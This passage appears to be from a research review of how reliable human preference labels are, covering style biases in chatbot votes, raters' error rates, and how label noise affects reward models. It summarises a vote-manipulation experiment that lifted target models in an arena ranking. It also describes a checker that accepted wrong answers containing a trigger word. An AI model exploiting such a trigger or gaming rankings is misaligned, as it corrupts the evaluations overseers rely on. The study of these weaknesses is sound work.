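### Ordinary answers and answers built to be hard

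Style has a small measured effect on votes between ordinary answers. At the published coefficients, an answer that is longer, has more citations or agrees more with the user beats an equally good answer between 51% and 58% of the time. These figures are for a typical difference between two answers, and an extreme difference could matter more.

The total error in votes is larger than these biases. Applying the accuracy formula to the Chatbot Arena audits and their successors implies that 9% to 22% of two-way votes went to the worse answer. If experts and voters make some of the same mistakes, the upper figure could rise to about 32%, as in the Llama battles example.

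Miss rates for ordinary answers range from 30% for programs that people could run to 87% for medical answers. No single value in that range is usefully typical. The 30% comes from paid evaluators who had ten minutes and a bonus for being right, and the 87% from lay people who had only their own judgement.

Three groups of researchers made the task harder, either on purpose or through training. Hosking and colleagues used assertive answers, which raised the miss rate to at least 91%. The disputed training in Wen and colleagues' study raised it to between 48% and 70%. Sharma and colleagues selected the most persuasive of 4,096 false answers. At the hardest level, raters chose it over the truth more than 35% of the time.

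That last figure is lower than the estimate from the same team's analysis of ordinary labels, which suggests that a false answer that agrees with the user would win about 50% to 56% of the time against an otherwise equal truthful answer that doesn't. The difference probably comes from the design of the hard test, in which the whole conversation concerned one claim and the truthful answer explained why the claim was wrong. In an ordinary conversation, the false statement may be a detail that raters never consider. Noise in the labels also pulls the ordinary figure towards 50%. A test with deliberately persuasive falsehoods can therefore produce fewer errors than everyday rating if it draws attention to the disputed point.

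### Time, tools and expertise

Raters tend to miss more errors when they have too little time to check, as Wen and colleagues' readers did. But more time isn't always enough. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a review and still caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did.

Attention matters too, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd overlooked most of the repetition in assertive answers, which takes almost no effort to check.

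Tools helped most where they gave a direct answer. Gong and colleagues' experts agreed with each other more when they could use test programs, although they took longer. *BigCodeArena*, where visitors see what each program does, has the highest implied accuracy of the voting sites. Its visitors may have had an easier task, because many faults in a game or web page are visible on screen.

Expertise mattered when raters needed specific knowledge. Translators separated human from machine translations far more clearly than the crowd did. The software developers' general experience was not enough to judge security, and in most pairs they saw no difference in security between the two programs. On general questions in MultiPref, specialists and crowdworkers contradicted each other no more often than they would if both groups were equally accurate and made only careless mistakes.

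These comparisons confound expertise, time and tools. Experts usually had more time than the crowd, and people with tools usually had both expertise and extra time. To separate the causes, researchers would have to have experts and lay people judge the same answers, and vary the time and tools independently.

### Noise in single labels and in rankings

A single label is mostly noise. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 Prolific raters compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time. If the two sets of raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 67% of the time, close to the earlier estimate of 69% for Anthropic's crowdworkers.

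After some of the comparisons, the researcher also secretly presented the answer the raters had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. The raters failed to object in 91% of cases. One rater had picked a careful explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

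A small bias becomes more important than noise once there are enough votes. The length coefficient of 0.25 on Chatbot Arena gives the longer of two equally good answers a 56% chance of winning, a 6-point advantage. With about 65 votes, the standard error of the win rate is also about 6 points. With 6,500 votes, it falls to about 0.6 points, but the advantage stays the same. Bias is therefore the main concern when ranking models from thousands of votes, while both bias and noise matter when training on individual labels.

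Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much a few bad votes can change a ranking. They treated about 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as correct. Then, for each of three models they picked, they replaced some of the votes with either random choices, as a bored visitor might make, or votes for that model, as a dishonest developer might cast.

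| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved two models five places in the ranking, one up and one down. These shifts reflect the ranking's imprecision as much as the effect of careless voters. Models in this collection had about 1,700 battles each on average. For an evenly matched model with that many battles, replacing 170 votes with coin tosses would typically change its total by six or seven wins, while chance in the original votes already makes that total uncertain by about 21 wins. The ranking was therefore too imprecise to separate those two models from their neighbors even before any votes were replaced.

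Hostile votes have a much larger effect. If all 170 replaced votes went to the same model, it would gain about 85 wins, because it would have won about half of those votes anyway. The three models rose 4 to 11 places. The attack was imperfect because the voter had to guess which anonymous answer came from the target model. The method recognized 91% to 100% of the target's answers but misattributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to the target. These errors may be why Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places when only 1% of the votes were hostile.

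The researchers also tested whether disagreement could identify careless voters. Four computer science students with no time limit compared answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. Kappas for their agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. Removing voters who disagree with the rest would therefore exclude many conscientious people on questions like these.

### Random and systematic errors in training

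Extra labels average out random errors but not a shared bias, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a reward model is likely to learn the bias and be little affected by the random errors.

Experiments mostly support this, but few compare the two kinds of error directly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy trained models lost as researchers reversed more labels. The first column comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, where the reversals were random. The other two come from *When Human Preferences Flip*, where Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to reverse using a rule based on features such as answer length.

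| Labels reversed | Random, HH-RLHF | Feature-dependent, UltraFeedback | Feature-dependent, HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 12.8 | 25.6 |

The first two columns are roughly comparable because both models started about 18 points above chance, although the models, training methods and test data all differed. When 30% of labels were reversed, random reversals removed about a quarter of that advantage, and feature-dependent reversals removed about 70%. A model's accuracy in picking the better of two answers did not always predict how well it wrote. On UltraFeedback, the model trained with 40% of labels reversed picked the better answer barely more often than chance, but its answers still beat its starting version's in 64% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the model trained on the unaltered labels.

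Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random label reversals with reversals linked to an irrelevant feature, using the same simulation for both. They represented true preferences as a direction in a space of features and measured the angle between that direction and the learned one. Averaged over error rates from 10% to 40%, the angle was 22 degrees with random errors and 34 degrees with feature-linked errors. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both cases.

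This test changed the distribution of the features as well as the type of error. The features followed a symmetrical bell curve in the reported runs with random errors and a skewed distribution in those with feature-linked errors. When Luo and colleagues used the bell curve for both, the two kinds of error did about equal harm. The paper doesn't report random errors with skewed features, so part of the 12-degree difference may come from the skew.

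Neither experiment quite reproduces the biases in the audits. The researchers reversed labels more often in certain kinds of pairs, but regardless of which answer had won. A rater who favors long answers always errs in favor of the longer one. No published experiment seems to have compared reversing human preference labels at random with reversing the same share in favor of a feature such as length, with everything else the same.

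Even errors that don't consistently favor one kind of response can do more damage on some pairs than on others. In *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversing 30% of labels changed the reward model's choice on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners changed it on 23%, and reversing the 30% that were closest changed it on 40%. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so random reversal may underestimate the damage from ordinary errors.

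Random errors can also produce a bias in the trained model. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 after 30% of the labels were randomly reversed. The added errors did not favor longer answers, but the reward model apparently relied more on length as the labels became less informative about quality.

By contrast, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in graded preference labels made no meaningful difference to a reward model, while replacing half the labels with random ones lowered its score moderately. The paper describes the shift as a calibration error, which might come from raters using a scale too generously. This differs from favoring long or agreeable answers, and it may leave the order of the answers largely intact.

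Training against automatic checkers offers a further clue, although it involves no human labels. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed at an error rate of 30%, so tolerance for random errors varies widely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker had a systematic fault and accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger such as the word "python". Training collapsed when the trigger always worked, was much slower when it worked 80% of the time, and was nearly normal at 50%.

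If the same holds for preference labels, a bias's consistency matters as well as its frequency. The style effects in ordinary votes are far from consistent, since an answer whose chance of winning rises from 50% to 56% because of a style feature still loses 44% of the time. A bias that always operates, such as accepting any program that looks complete, could be more dangerous even if it affects fewer pairs.

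### How far to trust the figures

Many of these audits are too small for the conclusions people might draw from them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raters make errors on 10% of plain answers and 20% of confident ones. The number of items needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Each group therefore needs about 200 items. With 60, roughly the size of Hosking and colleagues' groups, the chance of detecting it would be only about one in three. Their gap between tones was much larger, so it stands out even in a small sample.

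The requirement grows quickly for smaller effects and rarer errors:

- To measure miss rates, the auditor needs 200 wrong answers in each group. If a fifth of answers are wrong, that means checking 1,000 answers per group.

- To tell a 20% error rate from 25%, the auditor needs about 1,100 items per group.

- To establish that a feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the auditor needs about 540 pairs of otherwise equal answers that differ in that feature.

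The expert audits of Chatbot Arena covered between 100 and 320 battles, too few to detect a style bias of the usual size even if the researchers had looked for one. The estimates of how many battles are needed assume independent judgements, so an audit in which a few people judge many items needs a larger sample.

Hosking and colleagues and Kabir and colleagues supplied the reference judgements themselves, so outsiders can't tell how much their expectations influenced doubtful cases. Tests and known answers avoid this problem, so the 30% miss rate for faulty programs is one of the more trustworthy figures, despite the small number of evaluators.

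The choice of items can raise or lower an estimate. The bugs OpenAI inserted and the falsehoods Sharma and colleagues used made those tests harder than ordinary rating, while the clear-cut pairs Liu and colleagues used made correct choices easier. None of these samples gives the error rate for a random collection of answers.

Most of the highest miss rates also come from models released before 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. For the rater in the example, who guesses when two answers look equally sound, the share of wrong labels is m × e × (1 − e), where m is the miss rate and e is the share of wrong answers. If wrong answers fell from 20% to 5%, the share of wrong labels would fall from 6.4% to 3.8% even if the miss rate doubled from 40% to 80%.

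Published results probably overstate some effects because a strong bias is easier to publish than a weak one. Suppose the true error rates for two kinds of answer are 10% and 15%, and many teams compare them with 60 items per group. An observed gap would need to be about 12 points to be statistically significant. If journals accepted only significant results, every published gap in the expected direction would be more than twice the true gap of 5 points.

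Nobody seems to have measured selective publication in preference audits. It doesn't always favor bad news about raters, since voting sites benefit from evidence that their votes are sound. Several unexciting results have also been published, including Zhou and colleagues' finding on emphatic certainty. The large miss rates from small experiments are the most likely to shrink when someone repeats the work, while the modest coefficients from thousands of votes are less likely to change much.
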